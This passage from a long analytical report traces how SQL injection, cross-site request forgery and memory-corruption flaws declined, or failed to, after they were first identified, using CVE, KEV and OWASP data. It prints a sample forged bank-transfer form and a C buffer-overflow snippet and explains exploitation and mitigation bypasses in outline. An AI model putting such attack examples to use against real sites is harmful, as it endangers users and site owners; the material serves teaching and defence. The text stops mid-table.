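They also found that SQL injection and cross-site scripting flaws tended not to occur in the same application, and took this as a possible sign that developers had learned to prevent only SQL injection. This is weak evidence because the sample appears to have included only applications with at least one of the two flaws, so any application without one had to have the other.

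### The trough and the rise after 2009

The CVE catalogue became less reliable in the 2010s. In 2013 MITRE's Steve Christey said publicly that CVE could no longer guarantee full coverage of published vulnerabilities. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (Jericho, 2015) cited this warning in criticising a company that sold a device for blocking SQL injection attacks and had used the National Vulnerability Database to chart SQL injection over the five years to 2014.

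MITRE's trouble keeping up with new reports became serious in 2016. Reports of flaws in web applications fell slightly that year, but *Drop in Web App Flaws in 2016* (Lemos, 2017) cites a researcher at the security firm Imperva who said better security was unlikely to be the reason. Researchers had plenty of new flaws to find in other targets, such as industrial control systems and mobile applications. A low count of SQL injection records from these years is therefore poor evidence of a decline.

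The same applies in reverse to the rise that followed. TechBeacon's *The state of vulnerability reports* describes an analysis by the software company Micro Focus that attributed the surge in records mainly to a better process for assigning CVE numbers. The analysis also found that the database had begun to cover many more products.

Even with these gaps, SQL injection has not declined by number of records. GCVE lists 28,615 records under CWE-89, the label for SQL injection. If Scholte and colleagues' count is right, at most about 4,800 of them date from before 2010. That leaves at least 23,800 since then, or more than 1,400 a year, compared with 944 in 2006.

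### High in the catalogue, rare in tests

SQL injection rose from third to second in the 2025 CWE Top 25. MITRE reports that almost 1,000 more records had the label than in the previous year's data. Part of that increase comes from better labelling, since publishers supplied a flaw class for 67% of records, up from 53%. The change in rank also means less than it seems to, because SQL injection overtook out-of-bounds write, a memory flaw, in the year that MITRE started counting several related memory flaws separately.

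Only four of the SQL injection records in that data were on the KEV list, compared with 14 for use-after-free and 12 for out-of-bounds write, both memory flaws. SQL injection accounts for about 3% of the KEV entries across all 25 classes.

A few exploited flaws can still do enormous harm. In May and June 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer product used by companies. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites an estimate by the security company Emsisoft that the attack affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people. On the KEV list, a flaw this damaging counts the same as one that attackers used against a single company.

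The MOVEit attacks prompted CISA and the FBI to issue their alert in March 2024. The agencies called SQL injection a persistent class of defect in commercial software and pointed out that the industry had known for decades how to eliminate it. They asked senior executives to order formal reviews of their companies' code. They also wanted manufacturers to enforce parameterized queries through libraries that make the safe method the default and automatic checks on every proposed change. More than 25 years after the Phrack article, the agencies were still asking commercial developers to adopt its main recommendation.

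Tests of applications give a more favourable picture. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues security guidance, uses data on more than 2.8 million applications, contributed mostly by security companies. OWASP counts an application once for each flaw class found in it, however many times the flaw occurs, so its data measure prevalence, which the number of CVE records does not. It describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact" and cross-site scripting as "high frequency/low impact".

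OWASP groups SQL injection with 37 other flaw classes under "Injection" and does not give it a separate percentage. Injection fell from third place in 2021 to fifth in 2025 because two other categories, misconfiguration and software supply chain flaws, moved past it. It kept its position relative to the categories that had been next to it, so the drop is not evidence of a decline.

### Has the class declined inside frameworks?

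SQL injection could be rare in tested applications but common in the catalogue if most programmers now have tools that prevent it. Web developers usually build on a framework, a body of ready-made code for common tasks. Many frameworks write the SQL and pass the user's text as parameters by default, so a programmer who leaves the queries to the framework has few chances to make the mistake. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written by professional penetration testers, notes that hardly anyone now develops an application from scratch and that frameworks often handle key parts such as data storage.

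If this explanation is right, the flaws should be concentrated in applications that write their own queries, and the rate per application should fall even while the number of records rises. This fits the evidence that the shift towards obscure applications had begun by 2009 and that OWASP now finds the flaw in few of the applications it has data on. It also fits the FacturaScripts flaw, which involved a part of the query that parameters cannot protect.

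None of this evidence compares similar applications with and without a framework that parameterizes queries by default, so it doesn't show how much of the difference frameworks made. Companies that pay for security testing may also take more care in other ways, and their applications are probably overrepresented in OWASP's data. SQL injection has probably declined in applications that use these frameworks, but nobody has measured by how much. MOVEit, a commercial product with thousands of corporate customers, shows that the remaining flaws are not confined to hobby projects.

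### An interval that has not ended

The number of CVE records for SQL injection had shown no lasting decline by December 2026, so the interval is censored at 28 years, counting from December 1998. SQL injection's share of records first fell sharply in 2009, after about ten years, but the backlog makes that date unreliable. The class ranked second in 2025, which gives little reason to think the 2009 fall marked a lasting decline.

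The interval is shorter if we measure prevalence in tested applications. Litchfield found the flaw all too common in 2001 and OWASP found it infrequent in 2025, so it probably declined between 3 and 27 years after it was identified. We can't narrow that range because we lack comparable test results from the early 2000s. If we measure attacks instead, the MOVEit thefts show that the interval is at least 24 years, and the four KEV entries in the 2025 data show that attackers were still using SQL injection after that.

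## Cross-site request forgery

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker gets a website to act on a request that a logged-in user never meant to send. The first people to describe the flaw on the web doubted that it had a solution, but a remedy was public about a year later. Web frameworks and browsers now include defences, yet the number of CVE records for CSRF has kept rising. Attackers seem to exploit the flaw rarely.

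### How another site can act as the user

When a user logs in, a website gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request to that site, so the user doesn't have to enter a password for each page. Browsers traditionally did this even when a different site had triggered the request.

Suppose Alice has logged in to her bank and then opens an attacker's page containing this code:

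```html
<form action="https://bank.example/send-money" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="to" value="attacker">
  <input type="hidden" name="amount" value="1000">
</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit()</script>
```

The last line submits the form as soon as the page loads. Alice's browser sends the request to the bank and attaches her cookie. The bank recognises her session and transfers the money. The attacker never sees the cookie or the bank's reply. The same-origin policy, a browser rule, stops one site from reading another site's data but not from sending requests to it.

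Some sites also let users change things through GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and images. An attacker can then put the action's address in an image tag instead of using a form. The browser has to request the address before it can tell that there is no image there.

*Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) looked at about ten popular websites and describes serious flaws on four of them. At the savings bank ING Direct, an attacker's page could open a new account in the customer's name, add the attacker as a payee and transfer money out. On the discussion site MetaFilter, an attacker could change a user's email address and then ask the site to send the password there. On YouTube, an attacker could forge nearly any action a user could take.

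### From the confused deputy to a name

The underlying idea is older than the web. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) described an incident at a computing company where he had worked about eleven years earlier. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the company and the user and could not keep the two apart. Alice's browser has the same problem when it attaches her cookie to an attacker's request.

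Hardy's article is too early a starting point for the interval, because there were no websites to fix in 1988. The first known web description is *Client side trojan issue*, by developers of Zope, a system for building and managing websites. Huseby (2004), on a web security mailing list, dated it to May 2000 and credited Jim Fulton of the Zope community. Sitaker (2000) supports that date, having linked to the page on 9 May 2000 in *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, a message to Bugtraq, a widely read mailing list about security flaws. Sitaker also called the flaw a confused-deputy problem. This report uses the date of that message as the identification date.

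The Zope developers had successfully tried the attack on Netscape's server software and some web mail services. They explained that a website could check who a user was and what they were allowed to do, but not what they intended. They thought there was probably no solution, and suggested precautions such as turning off JavaScript and not visiting untrusted pages while logged in to anything important. Sitaker had defenses against some versions of the attack, but not against an innocent-looking form that the victim submits by hand.

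The flaw got its name 13 months later, on 15 June 2001. *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Peter W, 2001) replied to a Bugtraq message about the dangers of letting forum users post images. It argued that the problem was much larger than forums and described a remedy that Peter W had found in discussions earlier that month. The fix lag was therefore at most about 13 months from the first web description. If we measured from the naming instead, the lag would appear to be zero.

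Few people had noticed the earlier warning. The day before Peter W's message, Smith (2001) wrote on the same list that the flaw seemed obvious and wondered why nobody had come across it before. That September, Hathaway (2001) told other Zope developers that the flaw remained unfixed because it was "not well understood". Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, wrote on his blog in May 2005 that he hadn't known about the vulnerability. In 2008, Zeller and Felten found only four papers on CSRF in a large computer science library, compared with 72 on cross-site scripting. They thought so many sites were vulnerable most likely because developers either hadn't heard of the flaw or believed that defences against cross-site scripting also prevented it.

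### Secret tokens and framework defaults

Peter W's remedy was a secret token. The bank puts a long random value in a hidden field of each form and rejects any submission without it. The attacker can make Alice's browser submit a form but can't read the bank's page to learn the value. The bank must also stop accepting changes through GET requests, which don't normally carry a token.

Early versions were inconvenient. Peter W warned that single-use codes would interfere with the browser's back button. Zeller and Felten criticised one design that failed when a user had two forms open at once. They recommended putting the same random value in a cookie and in the form, and having the site compare the two. This worked with several forms open, and the server didn't have to store anything.

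A simpler option was to check the Referer header, in which a browser reports the address of the page that triggered a request. Peter W called this the 90% solution. But *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) measured 283,945 views of an advertisement and found that networks widely blocked the header to protect privacy. A site that required the header would have rejected requests from genuine users. The paper also described a new variant, login CSRF, in which the attacker logs the victim in to the attacker's own account. If the victim then saves a credit card there, the attacker can use it. Tokens tied to a user's account don't prevent this, because the victim hasn't logged in yet.

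The main weakness of tokens is that developers have to add them to every form and check them on every submission. A framework can do both automatically. Django had CSRF protection by December 2006, but as an add-on. Zeller and Felten urged framework authors to turn on such protection by default, so that sites would be protected even if their developers had never heard of the flaw.

OWASP dropped CSRF from its Top 10 in 2017, ten years after adding it. Willison, in *OWASP Top 10 2007-2017*, reports that OWASP did so because frameworks by then protected against it well enough by default.

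### Browser defences and the claim that CSRF is dead

Tokens don't change how the browser handles cookies. In 2016 browser developers proposed changing that with SameSite, a label a website can attach to a cookie. If the label is "Strict", the browser sends the cookie only with requests from the same site. With "Lax", the browser also sends it when the user follows a link from another site, but not when another site submits a form. "None" keeps the old behaviour. If Alice's bank labelled its cookie "Lax", the forged request would arrive without the cookie, and the bank would treat it as coming from someone who wasn't logged in.

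Scott Helme, who writes about web security, declared CSRF dead because of this feature, but in 2019 he acknowledged that few sites had turned it on. For *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*, Compagna, Jonker and colleagues used an automatic tool in spring 2020 to log in to 6,180 websites. They found that 92.3% had no SameSite label on the cookies that kept users logged in, and only 4.2% protected all of those cookies.

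Google therefore changed Chrome's default to treat unlabelled cookies as "Lax". The rollout began on 17 February 2020, paused in April because of the pandemic, and reached all the intended users on 11 August. Helme had welcomed the plan because website owners would get the protection without doing anything.

Compagna and colleagues studied 991 requests, collected from 74 websites, that changed something in a user's account. They estimated that the new default, "Lax", could protect 850 of them, or 86%. The others used GET or legitimately came from another site. The team also examined 20 sites that had switched SameSite off for their login cookies. Nine had at least one CSRF flaw, so their owners had given up the browser's protection without a complete defence of their own.

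Five years after Chrome's change, Valsorda (2025), in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, concluded that the default had mostly failed because it broke too many websites. The worst problems were with single sign-on, where a user logs in to one site through an account at another, because one site may need to submit a form to the other. Google had allowed for this by letting Chrome send an unlabelled cookie with another site's form if the cookie was less than two minutes old. Willison (2021), in *Exploring the SameSite cookie attribute for preventing CSRF*, traced a flaw in the dating site OkCupid to this exception. Mozilla tried the new default on half the users of a Firefox beta in 2020 but never released the change.

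Helme was right that the "Lax" label blocks the usual attack, but a site gets the full benefit only if its developers set the label themselves. The default was meant to protect sites whose developers did nothing. In Chrome it still protects them once a cookie is two minutes old, so it probably prevents many attacks. But the 86% is an upper limit, and it applies only to people using browsers with the new default, about half of users when Compagna and colleagues made their estimate.

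The SameSite label treats all subdomains of a site as the same site, so even when it is set correctly, an attacker who takes over an old blog at blog.bank.example can still forge requests to the bank's main site.

Valsorda recommends another browser feature, the Sec-Fetch-Site header, which all major browsers have sent since 2023. It indicates whether a request came from the same origin, from another part of the same site, from a different site, or directly from the user, for example through a bookmark. The server can refuse any form submission that came from somewhere else. Developers don't have to put anything in their forms, and a framework can make the check in one place. Version 1.25 of the programming language Go includes a ready-made check.

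The header works only for sites that use encrypted connections, and servers need a cruder check for older browsers. It also gives no protection until a site or its framework checks it. Still, it supplies much of what the Zope developers said the web lacked in 2000. The bank can see that the request didn't start on its own pages, though it still can't tell what Alice intended.

### Five records in 2006

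MITRE counted only five CSRF records among the 6,944 for 2006, or 0.07%, while professional testers were finding the flaw regularly. In 2007, Dark Reading's *Beware of the Quiet Ones* quoted MITRE's Steve Christey as seeing "a real disconnect" between what testers found and what researchers published. He thought researchers weren't looking for CSRF, and that someone who came across it might not see the implications.

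CSRF was also hard to detect automatically, because a tester has to work out which requests change something important and whether an attacker could predict everything in them.

Neuhaus and Zimmermann's model assigned 1.8% of the records for 2006 to CSRF, but their own check suggested that only a quarter of its CSRF assignments were correct. If so, the share falls to about 0.45%, or some 31 records. That is still six times MITRE's count, but both figures are tiny for a flaw that testers found so often. Neuhaus and Zimmermann described CSRF as a sleeping giant that was perhaps stirring.

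According to *Top 10 2007-Methodology* (2007), OWASP based that year's list on MITRE's 2006 data, in which CSRF ranked 36th. OWASP placed it fifth because it believed the flaw was more common than the data suggested and wanted developers to start protecting their applications.

OWASP added CSRF to the Top 10 on its own judgement, so the removal of CSRF in 2017 doesn't show how far its prevalence had fallen since 2007. Changes since 2017 are even harder to track because, as NVISO notes, OWASP's 2021 and 2025 lists include CSRF among the many flaws under "Broken Access Control". That category's ranking is little evidence of how common CSRF itself is.

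### WordPress and the rise in records

In 2007 MITRE predicted that CSRF reports would increase significantly if researchers began to focus on the flaw. The data for the CWE Top 25 contained 1,301 CSRF records in 2024 and 1,750 in 2025, an increase of 35%. CSRF made up 4.5% of all records in the 2025 data, more than 60 times its share in 2006. It rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024), and to third in 2025.

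CSRF's latest move, from fourth to third, is less significant than it looks. It passed out-of-bounds write, the memory flaw that SQL injection also overtook when MITRE changed its labelling. By MITRE's totals, CSRF's share of the labels in the Top 25 actually fell from 6.6% in 2024 to 6.2% in 2025, although the two lists don't contain exactly the same classes.

Many of the new records concern WordPress, a free system for building websites, and particularly its plugins, which independent developers write to add features. Two security companies, Patchstack and Wordfence, collect reports of WordPress flaws and publish them as CVE records. Patchstack assigned 7,007 of the 48,185 CVE records published in 2025, more than any other organisation, according to an analysis by Cisco's Jerry Gamblin reported in The Stack.

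WordPress plugins probably account for most of the CSRF records in the 2025 data. MITRE did not break down those records by publisher, but Patchstack's figures allow a rough estimate. Patchstack's *2025 mid-year WordPress vulnerability report* (2025) puts CSRF at 19% of the flaws it analysed in the first half of 2025. That percentage appears to refer to the 3,431 valid reports submitted through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. If so, Patchstack received about 650 CSRF reports in six months, equal to 37% of the 1,750 records that MITRE counted over twelve. If it received a similar number in the previous six months, the proportion would be about three-quarters, before counting anything that Wordfence or others reported.

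WordPress provides functions for creating and checking CSRF tokens, but plugin authors have to remember to use them. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) reports that 91% of the 11,334 WordPress flaws found in 2025 were in plugins, and only six flaws of any kind were in WordPress itself. The remaining CSRF flaws seem to be concentrated where protection still depends on the individual developer rather than on a framework's defaults.

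Some of these plugins have hardly any users. Wordfence's *The World’s Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025) describes a sharp rise in reports about plugins with fewer than 1,000 active installations, and in some cases fewer than 100. It also says that 69.6% of the flaws Patchstack had published were still unpatched. Wordfence competes with Patchstack, so it has an interest in making Patchstack's records look unimportant. Patchstack gives an average of 16,338 installations per report, but a few very popular plugins could produce that average even if most of the others had very few installations.

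The rise in records is therefore poor evidence that developers are making the mistake more often. Companies now pay people to search a huge collection of small programs for flaws like this one. MITRE correctly predicted that more searching would produce more records, and the true number of CSRF flaws may well have fallen in the meantime.

### Why attacks may be rare

None of the CSRF records in the 2024 or 2025 data was on the KEV list. Patchstack's ranking of the ten WordPress flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025 includes no CSRF flaws either. Most of the flaws in that ranking let an attacker attack a vulnerable site directly, so one program can try thousands of sites in a row. A CSRF attacker has to get a user of a particular site, often its administrator, to open a page while logged in. In one record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, for a CSRF flaw in the WordPress plugin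 OpenHook, CISA found no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

It is less clear how common attacks were in the past. In 2007, a consultant at the security company Mandiant told Dark Reading that his team regularly found the flaw in tests but rarely saw anyone use it. In 2008, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell called CSRF widely exploited. Both could be right if attackers concentrated on kinds of sites that Mandiant didn't investigate.

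Attacks may also go unnoticed, because the forged request comes from the victim's browser with a valid cookie and looks normal in the site's records. The KEV list also leaves out flaws in a company's own website, such as the one at ING Direct, because they have no CVE numbers. CSRF's absence from the list is good evidence that attackers rarely use it against distributed software such as WordPress plugins, but weaker evidence that they rarely use it against individual websites.

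### Different measures, different intervals

| Measure | What happened | Interval from first web description, May 2000 | Interval from name, June 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in OWASP's Top 10 | Dropped in 2017 because of framework defaults | About 17 years | About 16 years |
| Number of CVE records | Still rising in the data to June 2025 | At least 25 years, unfinished | At least 24 years, unfinished |
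| Use in real attacks | No KEV entries in the 2024 or 2025 data | Unknown | Unknown |

The first interval is the best available estimate of how long CSRF took to become less common in tested applications, though OWASP's decision came at the end of a gradual decline that may have begun years earlier. Nearly all of those 16 or 17 years were adoption lag. We can't calculate an interval for attacks without knowing whether they were ever common enough to decline.

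## Memory corruption across the software industry

Memory corruption is the oldest of the four flaw classes, and attackers still use it heavily. One subclass, the stack overflow, had nearly disappeared from Microsoft's vulnerabilities by 2014. Other memory flaws took its place, and the class as a whole made up about 70% of the company's vulnerabilities in both 2006 and 2019.

### How a program leaves its own memory

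In C and C++, programmers manage memory by hand. They set aside a block of a certain size, keep its address in a variable called a pointer, and free the block when the program no longer needs it. Neither language checks that the program stays inside the block or that it stops using the block after freeing it.

```c
char name[8];
strcpy(name, input);   /* copies all of input, however long it is */
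```

If the input is too long for the block, strcpy keeps writing into the memory after it. This is an out-of-bounds write, also called a buffer overflow. The block in this example is on the stack, where a program keeps the variables of the function it is running. The stack also holds the return address, which tells the program where to continue when the function ends. An attacker can send text just long enough to replace that address, so that the program jumps to a location the attacker chose. In the classic attack, that location holds code the attacker included in the same text.

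Reading out of bounds can reveal secrets or crash the program. *Characterizing Vulnerabilities in a Major Linux Distribution* (Tate, Bollinadi and Moore, 2020) gives an example from the image library ImageMagick, which used a number from an image file to pick an entry from a list of 256 without checking that the number was within range. A malicious file could therefore make the library try to read entry 1,000, past the end of the list.

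In a use-after-free, a program frees a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it. Suppose a web page's script deletes an image while another part of the browser still has the image's address. The browser may reuse that memory for text from the attacker's page. When the other part next uses the address, it reads the attacker's text to determine which function to run. These flaws mostly affect the heap, the area of memory for data that has to outlast a single function call.

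### Three possible start dates

The earliest candidate is a 1972 report for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson. *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, cites it as proof that people understood stack overflows by then. But the passage it quotes describes a different kind of memory corruption, in which an operating system copied data without properly checking the addresses involved, so a user could overwrite part of the system and take control of the machine. Few programmers outside military computing are likely to have read the report.

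On 2 November 1988, the Morris worm spread across the Internet, partly through a buffer overflow in fingerd, a Unix program that gives out information about users. The attack led to the creation of CERT/CC, a centre that passed vulnerability reports to software makers. But there was little discussion of defences for years afterwards, according to *Memory Errors* (2012), a history of this class of flaw by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues.

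That changed after November 1996, when Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" in Phrack. The article explained step by step how to exploit a stack overflow. The first defences appeared within about 14 months, and the Shostack + Friends Blog attributes them to the open discussion.

The Morris worm is the best starting point for the class as a whole, because from then on anyone who wrote networked software had reason to know about the danger. The 1996 article is a fairer starting point for measuring how quickly the industry reacted to stack overflows. Use-after-free needs a later date because, although flaws involving leftover pointers were public by 2001, many people assumed they could only crash a program. In 2007 and 2008, researchers showed that attackers could use them to run code.

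### Mitigations from 1997 to 2025

**Non-executable memory.** In 1997 Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, released a Linux patch that stopped programs from running code on the stack. By the 1970s, the operating system Multics already had hardware that prevented data from being run as code (Karger and Schell, 2002, *Thirty Years Later*). OpenBSD adopted a broad version of this protection in 2003, and Windows XP did in 2004. The protection stops attackers from running code that they have put into memory as data. Within months of releasing his patch, Peslyak himself published an attack that got around it by making the program jump to a function it already contained. Attackers later learned to chain together short pieces of existing code, which is called return-oriented programming.

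**Stack canaries.** StackGuard, which Cowan's team released in 1998, put a secret value called a canary between a function's variables and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary, which the program checks before the function returns. Canaries do not detect overflows on the heap. Windows has used a similar check since XP, and Microsoft's *Software Defense* (2013) lists the gaps in it. An attacker who can write directly to the return address leaves the canary intact. The program also checks the canary only at the end of the function, so an attacker could cause an error before then and take over the error-handling code. Microsoft developed a defence against this second attack, but it was off by default in the 2008 update to Windows Vista and became the default for new applications only with Windows 8, in 2012.

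**Address randomization** puts a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know where to jump. The PaX project introduced it for Linux in 2001, and Windows Vista brought it to most PC users in 2007. 32-bit machines had so few possible positions that an attacker could try them all. On newer machines, attackers usually find a way to make the program reveal an address first. *SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) lists six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that got past both randomization and non-executable memory. In several of them, the attacker overwrote the recorded length of a piece of text, so that a script reading the text also received the memory after it. One of the six attacked ProFTPD, the file-transfer server that the first public format-string exploit had also attacked.

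Control-flow integrity, which researchers proposed in 2005, checks every jump a program makes against the jumps its source code allows. Microsoft built a looser version into Windows starting in 2014, and Intel added hardware support to its processors in 2020. The technique blocks many attacks that reuse existing code, but it doesn't stop attacks that work without diverting the program. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of an attacker who overwrites isAdmin, a variable that records whether the user is an administrator, and so gains an administrator's rights without any forbidden jump.

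**Memory tagging.** Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all phones, announced memory tagging in 2018. The processor gives each small piece of memory one of 16 tags and stores the matching tag in the pointer. If the two differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error. Freeing a block changes its tag, so tagging can catch use-after-free as well as overflows. With random tags, a bad pointer still matches one time in 16. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, gives neighbouring blocks different tags and is designed to keep attackers from learning them. It is always on for the operating system's core and dozens of other programs. It cannot catch an overflow from one part of a block into another part of the same block, and older iPhones lack the hardware.

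All five are mitigations. If the defence works, the usual result is a crash instead of a break-in.

Stronger protection for existing C programs was possible but too slow. SoftBound, a research tool that recorded the limits of every pointer and checked them on each use, caught all out-of-bounds accesses but made programs 67% slower on average. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use. Most Linux distributions at the time left each program's main code at a fixed address because randomizing it slowed programs by about 10%.

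### Languages that remove the class

A memory-safe language prevents these mistakes instead of limiting the damage. It checks every access to a list or block against its size, and it doesn't let the programmer free memory that the program might still use. Most such languages free memory automatically with a garbage collector, a component that finds unused memory while the program runs. Lisp had one by about 1960, so for many kinds of program the remedy is older than any of the three start dates.

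Garbage collection takes time and memory and can interrupt a program at awkward moments, so it was unsuitable for most operating systems and browser engines, where many of the worst flaws were. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, checks how a program uses memory before the program runs and needs no garbage collector. In slides from a talk, Miller (2020), a security engineer at Microsoft, rated Rust as a complete solution for out-of-bounds access and use-after-free. He called C# a wonderful language that did not suit many kinds of systems software. Rust lets programmers switch off its checks in marked sections, so the protection depends on keeping those sections small.

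The fix lag therefore depends on the software. It was zero for an ordinary business application, but about 27 years for a browser engine or operating system, counting from the Morris worm to Rust. The Multics operating system makes the 27-year figure debatable. Its developers wrote most of it in PL/I, a language that requires a maximum length for every piece of text and cuts off anything longer. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of its security problems. They thought a programmer had to work very hard to create an overflow in PL/I or to avoid one in C. An operating system could avoid most overflows in the 1970s, although PL/I did not rule them out and also left programmers to free memory by hand.

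Although memory-safe languages exist, billions of lines of C and C++ remain. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues called rewriting them unrealistic, but AI tools have since made such rewrites much less work. Google has reported that Android's memory flaws fell sharply after it began writing new code in memory-safe languages.

### Stack overflows fade at Microsoft

Miller's slides break down Microsoft's vulnerabilities by cause and by the year the company fixed them. "Other memory flaws" in the table combines out-of-bounds reads on the heap, type confusion (treating one kind of object as another) and use of memory before the program has put anything in it.

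| Year | Stack corruption | Heap corruption | Use-after-free | Other memory flaws | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 31 (24%) | 37 (29%) | 10 (8%) | 11 (9%) | 39 (30%) | 128 |
| 2010 | 25 (11%) | 63 (28%) | 44 (20%) | 39 (18%) | 51 (23%) | 222 |
| 2014 | 3 (1%) | 27 (9%) | 184 (59%) | 49 (16%) | 50 (16%) | 313 |
| 2019 | 11 (2%) | 130 (19%) | 98 (15%) | 215 (32%) | 216 (32%) | 670 |

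Stack corruption vulnerabilities fell from 25 in 2010 to 10 in 2011 and never rose above 11 again in this data. Use-after-free increased eighteenfold between 2006 and 2014. It then fell by about half in 2016, probably in large part because Microsoft had changed how its browsers free memory. By then other memory flaws were increasing.

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) puts memory flaws at about 70% of the company's vulnerabilities every year. By Miller's categories, the share varied more, with 56% in 2011 and 84% in 2014, but it was 69% over all 14 years. The number of memory flaws grew fivefold, from 89 in 2006 to 454 in 2019. Microsoft had trained its developers, reviewed their code and given them tools for finding mistakes, but it concluded that the problem was getting worse. Miller's slides include a memory flaw that he introduced into the core of Windows himself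 in 2016.

Canaries can't explain all of the fall in stack overflows, since they don't stop programmers from making the mistake. Microsoft also credits tools that examine source code. A block on the stack exists only while one function is running, so a tool can often follow everything that happens to it. Pointers to the heap may be stored in many places and used much later, which makes them far harder to follow. Researchers may also have stopped looking for stack overflows once these overflows became hard to exploit. Microsoft observed that attackers had moved on to the heap.

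Attacks on stack overflows declined too. Miller said that Microsoft had not seen a single stack corruption exploit in 2014, according to a news report carried by Vulners, a vulnerability database. The mitigations seem to have reduced attacks of all kinds. Weston (2016), in *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, counted the more serious Microsoft flaws that attackers exploited within 30 days of a fix. The count fell from 61 out of 218 (28%) in 2010 to 18 out of 414 (4%) in 2015. These figures cover every cause, not just memory flaws. The share fell much more clearly than the number, because 2010 was an exceptional year and attackers had also exploited only 18 in 2007.

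In the talk *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, Miller (2019) described a shift from easily exploited stack overflows to expensive chains of several exploits. Many attackers turned to cheaper methods such as phishing. Ben Hawkes, who then led Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, was less optimistic about further mitigations. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* quotes him as saying that progress on browser mitigations had stalled and that exploit developers were ahead for the time being.

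### Buffer overflows in the wider record

The number of buffer overflows in MITRE's CVE records rose from 279 in 2001 to 541 in 2006, or by 14% a year, while their share of all records fell from 19.5% to 7.8%, or by 17% a year. Most of the fall in share came from a rapid increase in reports about web applications. Without cross-site scripting, SQL injection and PHP remote file inclusion, the share fell from 20% to 14%. In the advisories of operating-system vendors, where web applications were rare, it fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, and buffer overflows remained the most common type throughout.

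Van der Veen and colleagues extended the record to 2012 and counted a wider range of memory errors. The number of memory-error vulnerabilities fell after 2007, as did the total for all classes, but published exploits continued to increase. Memory errors made up 63% of the exploits in eight popular kits that criminals used to infect computers in bulk, although the figures for the individual kits add up to only 55%. The researchers thought the fall in vulnerabilities was probably due to developers writing better code, especially for web applications, and to people selling some of their discoveries instead of publishing them.

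Van der Veen and colleagues also saw no sign that stack and heap overflows, which together accounted for about 90% of memory exploits, would become less important. Two years later Miller reported no stack exploits. The two findings are compatible because the 90% figure combined stack and heap overflows and covered all software, including programs without Microsoft's defences.

In a 2012 post on his TaoSecurity blog, *Does Anything Really "End" In Digital Security?*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich responded to a claim that the era of memory corruption was ending. He searched a public database for buffer overflows, using August of each year as his reference point, and found 11 in 1997, 48 in 2000, a peak of 127 in 2004, 27 in 2006 and 45 in 2012. He concluded that the industry adds new problems without getting rid of old ones.

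The trend in Bejtlich's numbers depends on the starting year. Buffer overflows had fallen by almost two-thirds since 2004, had hardly changed since 2000, and had risen since 2006. The author he was answering replied that the count missed the main change, which was that the new defences might make a flaw found in 2011 hard to exploit. Bejtlich was right that buffer overflows had not gone away, but his count did not measure whether they had become less useful to attackers, as they had at Microsoft.

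Tate and colleagues examined 3,232 vulnerabilities that Ubuntu, a major Linux distribution, fixed in the first year after each of four releases. Out-of-bounds access was the most common type every time. It made up 24% of the classified flaws for the 2012 release, 39% for 2016 and 30% for 2018. They then looked more closely at 24 of these flaws. About half of the reports included a clear explanation of how the flaw was found, and the method was always fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of distorted inputs. As fuzzing tools improve, they can keep the number of reports high even if programmers make the mistake less often.

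### Memory corruption in 2025 and 2026

In MITRE's 2025 ranking, out-of-bounds write was fifth, use-after-free seventh and out-of-bounds read eighth. Out-of-bounds write fell from second the year before, but much of that drop probably comes from the new labelling. The three specific overflow classes that joined the list were classic buffer overflow (11th), stack-based overflow (14th) and heap-based overflow (16th).

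The KEV entries are more informative because they record actual attacks. Use-after-free had 14 entries and out-of-bounds write had 12, more than any class except operating-system command injection. Together with out-of-bounds read and the three specific overflow classes, they account for 39 of the 123 entries across the Top 25, or almost a third.

Four of the 39 were stack-based overflows, so the decline at Microsoft did not extend to the whole industry. In January 2025, for example, attackers were exploiting one in Connect Secure, an Ivanti product that gives employees remote access to their employer's network.

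Other companies' figures resemble Microsoft's. In Miller's slides, memory flaws make up about 66% of the vulnerabilities in Apple's iOS 12 and 72% in macOS 10.14, both released in 2018. In June 2025 the US National Security Agency and CISA were still urging software makers to move to memory-safe languages. The number of records for 2026 will be a poor measure of how often programmers still make these mistakes, because AI tools are now searching decades of old C code for flaws.

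### The intervals for stack overflows and for the whole class

| Class and measure | What happened | Interval from Morris worm, 1988 | Interval from "Smashing the Stack", 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
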